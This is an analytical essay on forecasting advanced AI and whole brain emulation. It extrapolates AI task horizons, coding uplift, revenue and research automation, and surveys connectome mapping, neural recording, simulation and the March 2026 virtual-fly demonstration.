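The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone that is easier to connect to software tasks. It calls an AI an automated coder when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group has usually tied this milestone to an 80% time horizon. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thinks the milestone requires from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings and moves the forecast about six months earlier.

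He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The 12-hour horizon is for 50% success, so a forecaster who requires 80% success can't use it directly. With the slope from the previous section's example, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings lower, at about 2.4 hours. A horizon of one working year is then 9.7 doublings away. With a four-month doubling time, it arrives in spring 2029 instead of the table's mid-2028.

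Kokotajlo has never been confident about the required horizon. In December 2025 he wondered, in the AI Futures Project's account of its model, whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Those two horizons are 10.2 doublings apart, which is almost three and a half years at four months per doubling and almost six years at 207 days. By its first update after the spring, the AI Futures Project thought it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

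The horizon also depends on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looks at software projects that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He estimates that public models' 50% horizon on these projects was already between a month and several years on 1 March 2026, around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The AI can write a set of tests and keep improving its program until they pass, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. In two such projects, Greenblatt's system did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work, though the code was low quality.

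Greenblatt thinks the horizon is two or three times *shorter* on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies than on METR's tasks. The horizons for the two kinds of task therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or nearly two years of progress at four months per doubling. His estimates come partly from a handful of his own experiments, so the factor of 20 is rough, but they show that "a month of work" is usable as a threshold only if the kind of work is specified.

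An AI also has to be fast and cheap enough to replace people. The *Timelines Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used a stricter milestone called the superhuman coder. It estimated the horizon this would require and added time for making such a system 30 times faster and cheaper.

### Growth that gets faster

The AI Futures Project's model treats the horizon as a function of effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. A shortage of chips can therefore delay the forecast date, and AI that helps with research can bring it forward. The model usually assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes less additional effective compute than the one before.

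The AI Futures Project argues for this on the grounds that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Those systems would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Greenblatt describes how this could happen: once a system reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes, it can keep working for as long as the task takes, so further doublings become easier.

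In a simplified version, the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. The time for N doublings is

months needed = d × (1 − r^N) ÷ (1 − r)

Even infinitely many doublings take only d ÷ (1 − r) months. With d = 4 and r = 0.9, that is 40 months. The two curves compare as follows, starting from the 80% horizon of 2.4 hours in February 2026.

| 80% horizon required | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
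|---|---|---|
| One month | 24 months | 19 months |
| One year | 39 months | 26 months |
| Three years | 45 months | 28 months |
| 100 years | 65 months | 33 months |

With the faster curve, assuming that an automated coder needs a 100-year horizon instead of a one-month horizon delays its predicted arrival by 14 months instead of 41. But forecasters now have to estimate r, which is at least as hard. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, notes that changing the corresponding setting in the AI Futures model could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with a plain exponential in December 2025, his forecast became five years later, 2034, or 2030 if he also assumed a four-month doubling time.

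Kokotajlo doubted that the faster growth since 2024 was evidence of an accelerating curve. Scores on other benchmarks had also started rising faster, and the argument about infinite horizons doesn't apply to those. He thought a more likely cause was that developers had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successful attempts. They can't keep increasing it at that pace once it uses most of the computing power in training, so growth might slow again. Greenblatt does see acceleration, though in a single favourable area, software projects that are easy to check.

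### Measuring the speed-up of programmers

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast the automated coder in 2026. Its preferred one uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

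Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months. Changing one number at a time shows how much each affects the result.

| Assumption changed | Months left |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 |
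| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |

Under this method, how far AI has already come is a major uncertainty, because it is harder to measure than a horizon. The threshold is now a minor issue. The figure of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that found an uplift of up to 1.2. METR thinks this result is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

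The rate is uncertain too. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, though some of the increase may come from a change of sample or method, because the 1.25 was a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 was a geometric mean. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, which is a doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months to correct for Claude Mythos Preview being unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

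The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks. The method extends this relationship to the revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, a threshold that again has to be guessed.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate groups, because the same people chose the numbers for each method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing but may have been biased without noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

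The authors adjust the model's output using their own judgment. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Lifland adds time for mistakes nobody has found yet. The group's previous model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030, which he now thinks was closer. In December 2025, his range ran from a 10% chance by mid-2027 to a 90% chance by 2085, which shows better than the median how much uncertainty the trend leaves.

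### Counting income instead of tasks

Hanson measures progress by AI's share of world income, which avoids the question of which tasks matter. In the answer that gave 2150 as his median, he observed that human workers receive far more of that income than machines do, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. He would start to worry about AI displacing people once AI's share was high, but it had long been very low and had risen very slowly.

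He named no threshold and no growth rate, but both are easy to supply. Suppose AI companies earned $100 billion a year in mid-2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) said that Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year in May, and he thought Anthropic and OpenAI together were on course to pass $200 billion by December. Suppose also that the world's workers earn a constant $60 trillion a year, roughly half of world output.

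| Yearly growth in AI revenue | Until 10% of labour income ($6 trillion) | Until 50% ($30 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10 years (2036) | 14 years (2040) |
| 3-fold | 3.7 years (2030) | 5.2 years (2031) |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years (2028) | 2.5 years (around the start of 2029) |

AI revenue would reach the 50% level as late as 2150 only if it grew by less than 5% a year on average, relative to wages. Hanson's premise that AI's share rises very slowly was reasonable when he gave his answer, but it no longer holds. His date could still be right if revenue levels off far below these thresholds, perhaps because AI runs out of work it can do well. But that would mean predicting a break in the trend in Hanson's own measure, which needs a separate argument.

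Income is also an imperfect measure of how much work AI does. Offices once employed people to do arithmetic all day, and machines now do practically all of it for a negligible share of income. If competition makes AI equally cheap, AI could do half of today's work while earning much less than half of today's wages, and an estimate based on income would give a date that is too late. The estimate can also be too early, because if one company buys AI from another and resells it, adding up their revenues counts the same work twice.

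### Why no growth rate need last

Extrapolating from short revenue records produces absurd dates. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project started from $20 billion a year and 4.1-fold annual growth, and calculated that AI companies would earn $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. Wiblin did the same calculation for Anthropic alone in July 2026. Its revenue had grown for five and a half months at a rate equivalent to 85-fold a year, which would take it to the world's present output in early 2028. Half a year of extra data moved the date by almost four years, which mostly shows how unstable extrapolations from short records are.

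Part of the growth in early 2026 is hard to repeat. The world's supply of computing power for AI roughly triples each year, so revenue can grow faster than that only if companies use a larger share of their computing to serve customers or earn more from each unit of it. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May. At 38%, revenue is 1.6 times the cost of running the models, and at 70% it is 3.3 times, so the wider margin alone doubled revenue for a given cost. Another doubling would need a margin of 85%, and the one after that 92.5%, which customers with a choice of suppliers are unlikely to accept.

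Tenfold growth is an especially unreliable assumption for this reason. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but AI Futures expected this to slow soon and used five- to sevenfold as its median. Threefold growth could continue for as long as computing power keeps tripling. According to Wiblin, however, the number of machines that print the chips increases by only 20% a year, so the rest of the growth has to come from better chips or from diverting production to AI. The slow row in the table could also be wrong, because if AI that can do a whole job arrives during those fourteen years, growth of 1.5-fold a year would greatly underestimate demand.

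### AI that speeds up AI research

All these curves would steepen if AI made AI research much faster. According to Wiblin's summary of what Anthropic reported in 2026, Claude writes 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and each employee produces eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude's success rate on difficult, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months.

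The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked cases where its researchers thought they had gone in a wrong direction, and Claude Mythos suggested a better one 64% of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, it did so only 20% of the time. AI models also judged which direction was better.

In METR's simple model, automating most research tasks can multiply human labour much more than it speeds up research. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, human labour goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as far, which is twice as far when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as far when it does 99%. But research also needs computing power for experiments, so the model raises labour to a power, between about 0.1 and 0.35 under Kwa's assumptions. A hundredfold increase in labour then makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as productive, unless computing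 power grows too.

In the model, the log-odds that AI can do a given research task rise in a straight line as the logarithm of effective compute grows. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of tasks in January 2026, that algorithms were improving fivefold a year and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Together these make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. If that rate simply continued, the time to 99% from a starting point of 37.5% would be

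years left = s × (ln 99 − ln 0.6) ÷ ln 13

The number s measures how slowly better AI turns into automation, and Kwa put it between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoint, 2.85, the formula gives 5.7 years, or late 2031. It gives the start of 2029 for 1.5 and spring 2034 for 4.2. His full model also includes feedback from automation, slower growth in computing after 2029 and algorithmic improvements that get harder to find, and its median date is in 2032.

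Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, and its parameters are mostly educated guesses. He wanted to test it on earlier data, but there is hardly any because AI did so little AI research before 2025. Still, he concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Greenblatt's median for a related milestone, at which AI contributes more to a leading company's AI research than all its human researchers do, is early 2031.

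Direct evidence of feedback was mixed in mid-2026. Mythos Preview brought six months' worth of progress in three months on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but the pace returned to normal over the next two months, even though staff were using the model in their research. Wiblin thought training a much bigger model might be enough to explain the jump, but he warned that two data points only two months apart can't settle the question. He wouldn't have been shocked if Anthropic's next release showed progress speeding up again.

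Anyone who adds feedback to a recent trend has to avoid counting the feedback twice. The AI Futures Project found this mistake in its own model in 2026. It had treated the current pace as what people would achieve without AI, then sped it up to account for AI's help, although the current pace already included some of that help. This made the forecasts too early.

### What could slow the trend

Researchers have become much more productive before without progress speeding up much. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a doctoral student a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands, but its progress hasn't accelerated in proportion. If problems keep getting harder, AI labour may have to grow exponentially just to maintain the present pace.

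Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, because of limits on chip production or because investors balk at the amount of money required. He already saw signs of a shortage of memory chips. Wiblin estimates that spending on AI data centres is about $600 billion in 2026, and that they would need to bring in about that much revenue every year to earn a good return. That is three times what he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning by the end of the year. If revenue disappoints, investment could fall, slowing the growth in computing power.

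People may also slow AI deliberately. In 2026, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop the means to manage the speed of AI development. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible, so they are not predictions of what governments and companies will allow. A one-year pause in training could delay a milestone by less than a year if companies kept adding chips during it, or by more than a year if the pause also discouraged investment.

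For forecasts based on income, AI also has to manage work that has no set of correct answers. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. If balances kept growing tenfold a year, they would pass $60,000 in about nine months. The test's creators think a good human player could exceed that amount. But when the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it sometimes forgot to order food in time and bought 120 eggs although the café has no way to cook them. Many new cafés run by people also fail, and nobody has figures from a second year to calculate a rate of progress.

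## What brain emulation requires and how fast it is advancing

Forecasts based on computing power, task length or income all need someone to decide which value counts as human level. Brain emulation has a more definite endpoint. If a computer model reproduces a human brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would, it has human abilities. In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) contrasted this goal with AI, for which they saw no clear measure of how far the field still had to go.

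Emulation also requires less theory. Researchers need to know what the brain's parts do and how they connect, but in principle they don't need to know why that arrangement produces intelligence.

### Copying the mechanism

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces how the system does it, down to some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write new entries in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the real memory or report that it had none.

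The difficulty is choosing the level of detail. Emulation is possible only if details below some level don't affect behaviour, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip and think only about the bits it stores. At a 2007 workshop that fed into the roadmap, most participants guessed that this level lies between networks of simple spiking neurons and models that track the chemicals inside each part of a cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running a human brain takes 10^18 operations a second at the simple end of that range and 10^25 at the detailed end, so the computing power needed is uncertain by a factor of ten million.

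Schons, a physician who led the project behind the 2025 report, argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some cells other than neurons, the hormones and other signals that adjust how neurons respond, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of these. Schons divides the work into mapping a brain's wiring, recording its activity, and running a model fitted to both.

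### Mapping the wiring

To make a connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two, so people have to check the result. This proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches.

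| | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| First worm connectome (1986) | about $16,500 |
| Recent projects on small animals | about $100 |
| Mouse, for proofreading alone | about $1,000 |
| Needed for a billion-dollar mouse connectome | $10 |
| Needed for a billion-dollar human connectome | $0.01 |

These figures come from Schons, who gives the $100 figure for small animals such as fruit flies. Zanichelli and colleagues give it for larval zebrafish. The two animals have similar numbers of neurons, so the difference hardly affects the trend.

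The cost fell from $16,500 to $100 in about 39 years, halving every 5.3 years on average. At that pace, the mouse figure would take 35 years to fall from $1,000 to $10. Human neurons are no simpler than mouse neurons, and a fall from $1,000 to $0.01 would take 88 years. But most of the cost is human labour, and automation could remove much of that within a few years, so the average pace since 1986 may be a poor guide to future costs.

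The largest finished connectome belongs to a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in September in *A connectomics milestone*, after a decade of work by Google and the Janelia Research Campus. The connectome contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace signals from the senses to the muscles. The same partnership's record in 2020 was half of a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons.

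Zebrafish larvae should come next. Several teams have imaged whole larval brains, including one from a fish whose neural activity researchers had already recorded. Schons expected the full connectome of that fish in 2026. By September, Google had released a preliminary version of the combined data, but the fully proofread map was still to come.

Work on mammals has covered only small pieces of brain. The largest densely reconstructed part of a mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, and researchers have proofread only a small fraction of them. In a human sample of similar size, researchers fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole mouse brain by 2033.

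### What automated proofreading would save

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The table below uses the midpoint of each range and varies only how much proofreading people still have to do. The last column shows the cost of mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons at the same cost per neuron.

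| Proofreading left for people | Mouse connectome | Cost per neuron | Human connectome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $14.25 billion | $204 | $17.5 trillion |
| One tenth | $1.65 billion | $24 | $2 trillion |
| One eightieth | $425 million | $6 | $520 billion |
| None | $250 million | $3.57 | $310 billion |

The third row represents PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google Research that Schons says cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Before joining two fragments, it scores how closely the result would match the shape of a real neuron. If it works this well on a whole mouse brain, the connectome would cost less than half a billion dollars. Imaging would then be the larger expense, and fully automating proofreading would save only another $175 million.

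The mouse result also depends on the starting price of proofreading. At $1,000 per neuron, the figure Schons gives elsewhere, proofreading costs $70 billion before automation and $875 million after an 80-fold cut. Imaging brings the total to about $1.1 billion, so the project would slightly exceed a billion-dollar budget even with the same software.

Nobody has tested such software on a whole mouse brain, because nobody has imaged one in enough detail. Januszewski and Jain, whose team develops PATHFINDER, write that even a fly brain currently takes years of human checking and annotation. This is some reason to be cautious about the 80-fold figure, although the fly project began long before the latest software existed.

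Automated proofreading greatly reduces the cost for a human brain, but the estimate in the last row is still about 300 times a billion-dollar budget, and it is probably too low. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain would take up about one exabyte and images of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 times as much, although the human brain has only about 1,200 times as many neurons. If imaging costs grow with the amount of data, imaging a human brain would cost $500–700 billion.

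Imaging therefore has to get cheaper too. The leading candidate is expansion microscopy, in which researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer that swells and enlarges it up to twentyfold. Ordinary light microscopes can then show details that once required an electron microscope. Researchers can also stain particular proteins to identify the type of neuron. The nonprofit E11 Bio uses this to give each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so that software is less likely to confuse it with its neighbours.

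Schons thinks these advances could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, although in the same essay he also estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Wellcome expected imaging alone to cost more than twice $100 million, so better proofreading could not bring the total that low without cheaper microscopy.

### Recording activity

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds or how quickly it recovers after firing. Researchers need recordings from a living brain to set these values.

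In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five neurons 200 times a second each, or 1,000 measurements a second in total. Using proteins that glow when a neuron is active, microscopes can now follow about a million mouse neurons, though they measure each one only about 20 times a second. Schons describes this as a 1,000-fold gain in 40 years, to about a million measurements a second, but multiplying his own figures gives about 20 million, a 20,000-fold gain.

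He estimates that sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. When recording would reach those rates depends heavily on which figure for its past improvement is right.

| | 1,000-fold gain | 20,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4 years | 2.8 years |
| Shortfall for a mouse | 14,000-fold | 700-fold |
| Years until a whole mouse brain | 55 | 26 |
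| Years until a whole human brain | 96 | 55 |

Even these dates may be too early, because recording may not keep improving at the same pace. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and light microscopes can't image deep into a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording of individual neurons in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Imaging dead tissue doesn't face these limits, because researchers can slice it and image it for as long as they like.

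No team has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once, the 2025 report's threshold for "whole brain". The best recordings cover about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and roughly 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. The worm has only 300 neurons, but it twists and swings its head so quickly that software loses track of the neurons. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, and researchers can hold their heads still in a gel, but most recordings measure each neuron only about once a second, far too slowly to catch individual spikes. A newer method has recorded about 30,000 neurons more than 200 times a second, but the team has so far presented data from only one fish.

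For mice and humans, researchers therefore hope to infer activity from structure. They would learn the relationship in small animals, where they can measure both, then apply it to larger brains, where they have only the wiring and some chemical markers. Nobody has shown that this works, and results from the worm suggest that wiring alone won't be enough. When researchers activated individual neurons and measured the responses across more than 23,000 pairs, signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside the synapses.

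### Running the model

Computing power is a smaller problem, at least if simple models of neurons are good enough. Schons estimates that a basic model of a mouse brain needs about 20 graphics processors (GPUs) and a human one about 20,000. The processors would spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating, so memory and the connections between chips would limit speed more than computing power does.

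In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. MRI can't show individual neurons, so the researchers had to guess most of the wiring by extrapolating from a scan of one author's brain. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The experiment showed that a computer can run a network of that size, but it is weak evidence about whether a human brain would behave in the same way.

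The worm is better evidence that data are the main obstacle. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and an ordinary computer can run 300 model neurons, yet nobody has emulated it. One of the most complete attempts, a 2024 model called BAAIWorm, includes 136 neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl toward an attractive chemical.

Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the predictions held up for at most about 20 seconds. From the way the errors shrank as the team added data, they estimate that extending accurate prediction to 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. That is for an animal with 300 neurons. (This method ignores the wiring diagram, which might reduce the amount of data needed.)

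Computing could become the main obstacle again if simple models of neurons aren't enough. Schons's 20,000 GPUs provide about 10^19 operations a second, a millionth of the 2008 estimate for a model that tracks the chemicals in each part of a neuron.

### The 2008 roadmap against the record

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if models of neurons' electrical behaviour were detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. They also listed milestones along the way, most without dates.

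| What they expected in 2008 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation right away | Complete wiring for worm and fly, but no emulation of either |
| A microscope with 1,000 electron beams within ten years, imaging a billion voxels a second | Wellcome's 2023 plan implies about 160 million a second per microscope |
| A million-dollar computer able to run a human brain of simple spiking neurons in 2019 or 2042, depending on the trend | A 14,000-GPU machine ran a reduced version at 1/120 speed in 2024 |
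| Emulation of simple mammals one to two decades before a human | Dense wiring for about 0.2% of a mouse brain |

A mouse brain contains about 5 × 10^17 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measuring ten nanometres on each side. Wellcome's plan was to image one with 20 microscopes in about five years, which would require each microscope to image about 160 million voxels a second. The roadmap estimated that a single beam could image about a million a second in 2008. The planned microscopes would be much faster than those of 2008, but only about a sixth as fast as Sandberg and Bostrom had expected by 2018.

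The two computing dates come from different price trends, one for supercomputers and one for ordinary computers. A machine with 14,000 GPUs costs far more than $1 million, so it is fairer to compare it with the roadmap's dates for a billion-dollar project, which were 2008 on the supercomputer trend and 2023 on the ordinary-computer trend. The 2024 run was slower than real time even though it simulated too few synapses, so the supercomputer trend was clearly too optimistic and the ordinary-computer trend was somewhat optimistic.

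Sandberg and Bostrom named computing power and money for large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold emulation back. They were right that scanning would be expensive, but the shortage of activity data has mattered more than the shortage of computing power. They did list as an open question whether anyone could infer a neuron's behaviour from its image. They also warned that progress would be hardest to predict in areas that depended on a few specialists and had no commercial market. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so the warning still applies.

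The main forecasts in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) are still unresolved. A mouse emulation in the 2030s would fit the roadmap, but no one has yet emulated an invertebrate, which researchers could already have attempted in 2008 according to the paper.

### Dates for a fly, a mouse and a human

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, between 2029 and 2034. He thinks this needs about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

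He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic. His error bars allow for ten times the cost, ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more years for the human, which would move the human date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He gives no probabilities, so it is unclear whether he considers the late 2040s about 50% likely or close to the best case. He based the dates on conversations with experts and guesses from trends, and gives no calculation that others could repeat.

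The trend in mapping costs supports this forecast better than the trend in recording does. At today's prices for microscopes and storage, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the whole emulation. If mapping costs keep halving every 5.3 years, they will fall about 14-fold in twenty years, enough to bring the map within his budget. But even on the more favourable trend in the earlier table, whole-brain recording won't reach human scale until around 2081, so a human emulation in the 2040s would have to infer most neurons' behaviour from structure. The small-animal projects are therefore an important early test. If nobody can predict a fly's neural activity from its wiring and chemistry by 2034, the human date will be much harder to defend.

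The forecast date for human brain emulation has hardly moved since 2008, which is unusual for a technology that keeps missing its early milestones. But the two forecasts are not independent, since Anders Sandberg is among the experts Schons thanks for their help, so their agreement is less reassuring. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, also reported that fly and zebrafish emulations could be three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away. This adds little independent support, because the institute was describing the report that Schons led, which one of the institute's investigators co-wrote.

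AI might speed up the work, and better tracing software already has. Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole process, because it has dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve handling tissue at a pace set by chemistry. Faster AI progress would therefore speed up emulation less than it would speed up research done entirely on computers.

### The virtual fly of March 2026

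In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and the claim spread to millions of people within days. If the claim had been true, Eon would have reached the first of Schons's milestones years early.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest system that combines a published brain model of about 140,000 simple neurons, a separate model of the fly's visual system and a published virtual body with 87 joints. The program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. A taste of sugar or a touch of virtual dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a handful of the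 more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. One pair controls steering, another neuron sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.

Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, compute the leg movements instead of the brain model. The team chose many of the links between neurons and movements by hand. The company calls the activity in the visual system somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does. It also acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

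About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues released a preprint that showed how easily such a demonstration can mislead. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the hybrid, which they called a digital sphinx, learned to walk. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training.

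The sphinx isn't an exact replica of Eon's system. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon describes walking controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. Either way, a realistic walk isn't evidence that the brain model is right, because the fly would walk much the same with a wrong one. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, suspects even a random network could have produced the walk, and he says Eon hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the fly isn't a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

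The part of the demonstration that does support the brain model comes from earlier work. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues sent simulated sugar signals into the same wiring diagram, without a body, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. In that case, the path from taste to feeding came from the fly's actual connections. But the researchers had silenced most of the brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model covered only feeding and grooming.

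### What a valid test would require

Brunton's experiment suggests that every such demonstration should compare the fly's real wiring with a randomly shuffled version and with another animal's wiring, using the same body and the same training for all three. If all three behave equally well, the behaviour is no evidence for the emulation. If only the real wiring reproduces what flies do, the case is much stronger, especially if it does so in situations that the developers didn't use to adjust the model.

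Behaviour alone would still not be enough. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that in a simple environment there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so a very crude brain model can look competent. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so its criticism isn't hostile to the goal. It wants tests to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. For example, a fly's brain keeps track of the direction the fly is facing, and a good emulation should do so in the same way. The model should also respond differently to sugar depending on whether the simulated fly is hungry or has just eaten.

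A stronger test is to intervene in the same way in the fly's brain and in the model, for example by silencing the same neuron, and check whether both change in the same way. This is harder to pass by accident than predicting ordinary activity, because a program can learn patterns in recordings without learning what causes them. Zanichelli and colleagues also call for tests that use interventions, and note that the field has no standard criteria for success.

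To claim they had copied a particular animal, researchers would have to show that its memories survived. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed training an animal before scanning its brain, then checking whether the emulation kept what the animal had learned. Eon's fly could not pass this test, because the team built it from several published models, none of them based on a trained fly.

### Why learning over days is still missing

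A fly can learn to avoid a smell and remember to avoid it later, which requires changes in its brain. Most brain models have fixed connections, so they respond to a smell the same way the thousandth time as the first. The 2025 report rates models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years, and no current model comes close to learning over the longer periods.

A connectome shows a brain at a single moment. Researchers have to kill the animal to map its synapses, so they can't map the same brain a week later to see which ones changed. They could compare trained and untrained animals, but they would have to distinguish the effects of training from ordinary differences between individuals. Even in worms of the same age, which have unusually uniform nervous systems, 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two individuals.

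Recordings from living animals are too short to fill the gap. One large worm study recorded each animal for 16 minutes, and the main zebrafish dataset covers about two hours from one fish. These methods also can't detect much of what controls learning. Researchers have identified more than 100 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can change how neurons respond for minutes or hours, in the zebrafish brain. But they have working sensors for only a few of the brain's chemical signals.

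Errors also build up over time. A model that predicts neural activity well for 20 seconds would have to remain accurate more than 4,000 times as long to cover a day. It would need the right rules for strengthening and weakening synapses, though it wouldn't have to predict every spike. A small mistake in those rules might go unnoticed in a short test but could erase a memory or make activity run out of control by the next day.

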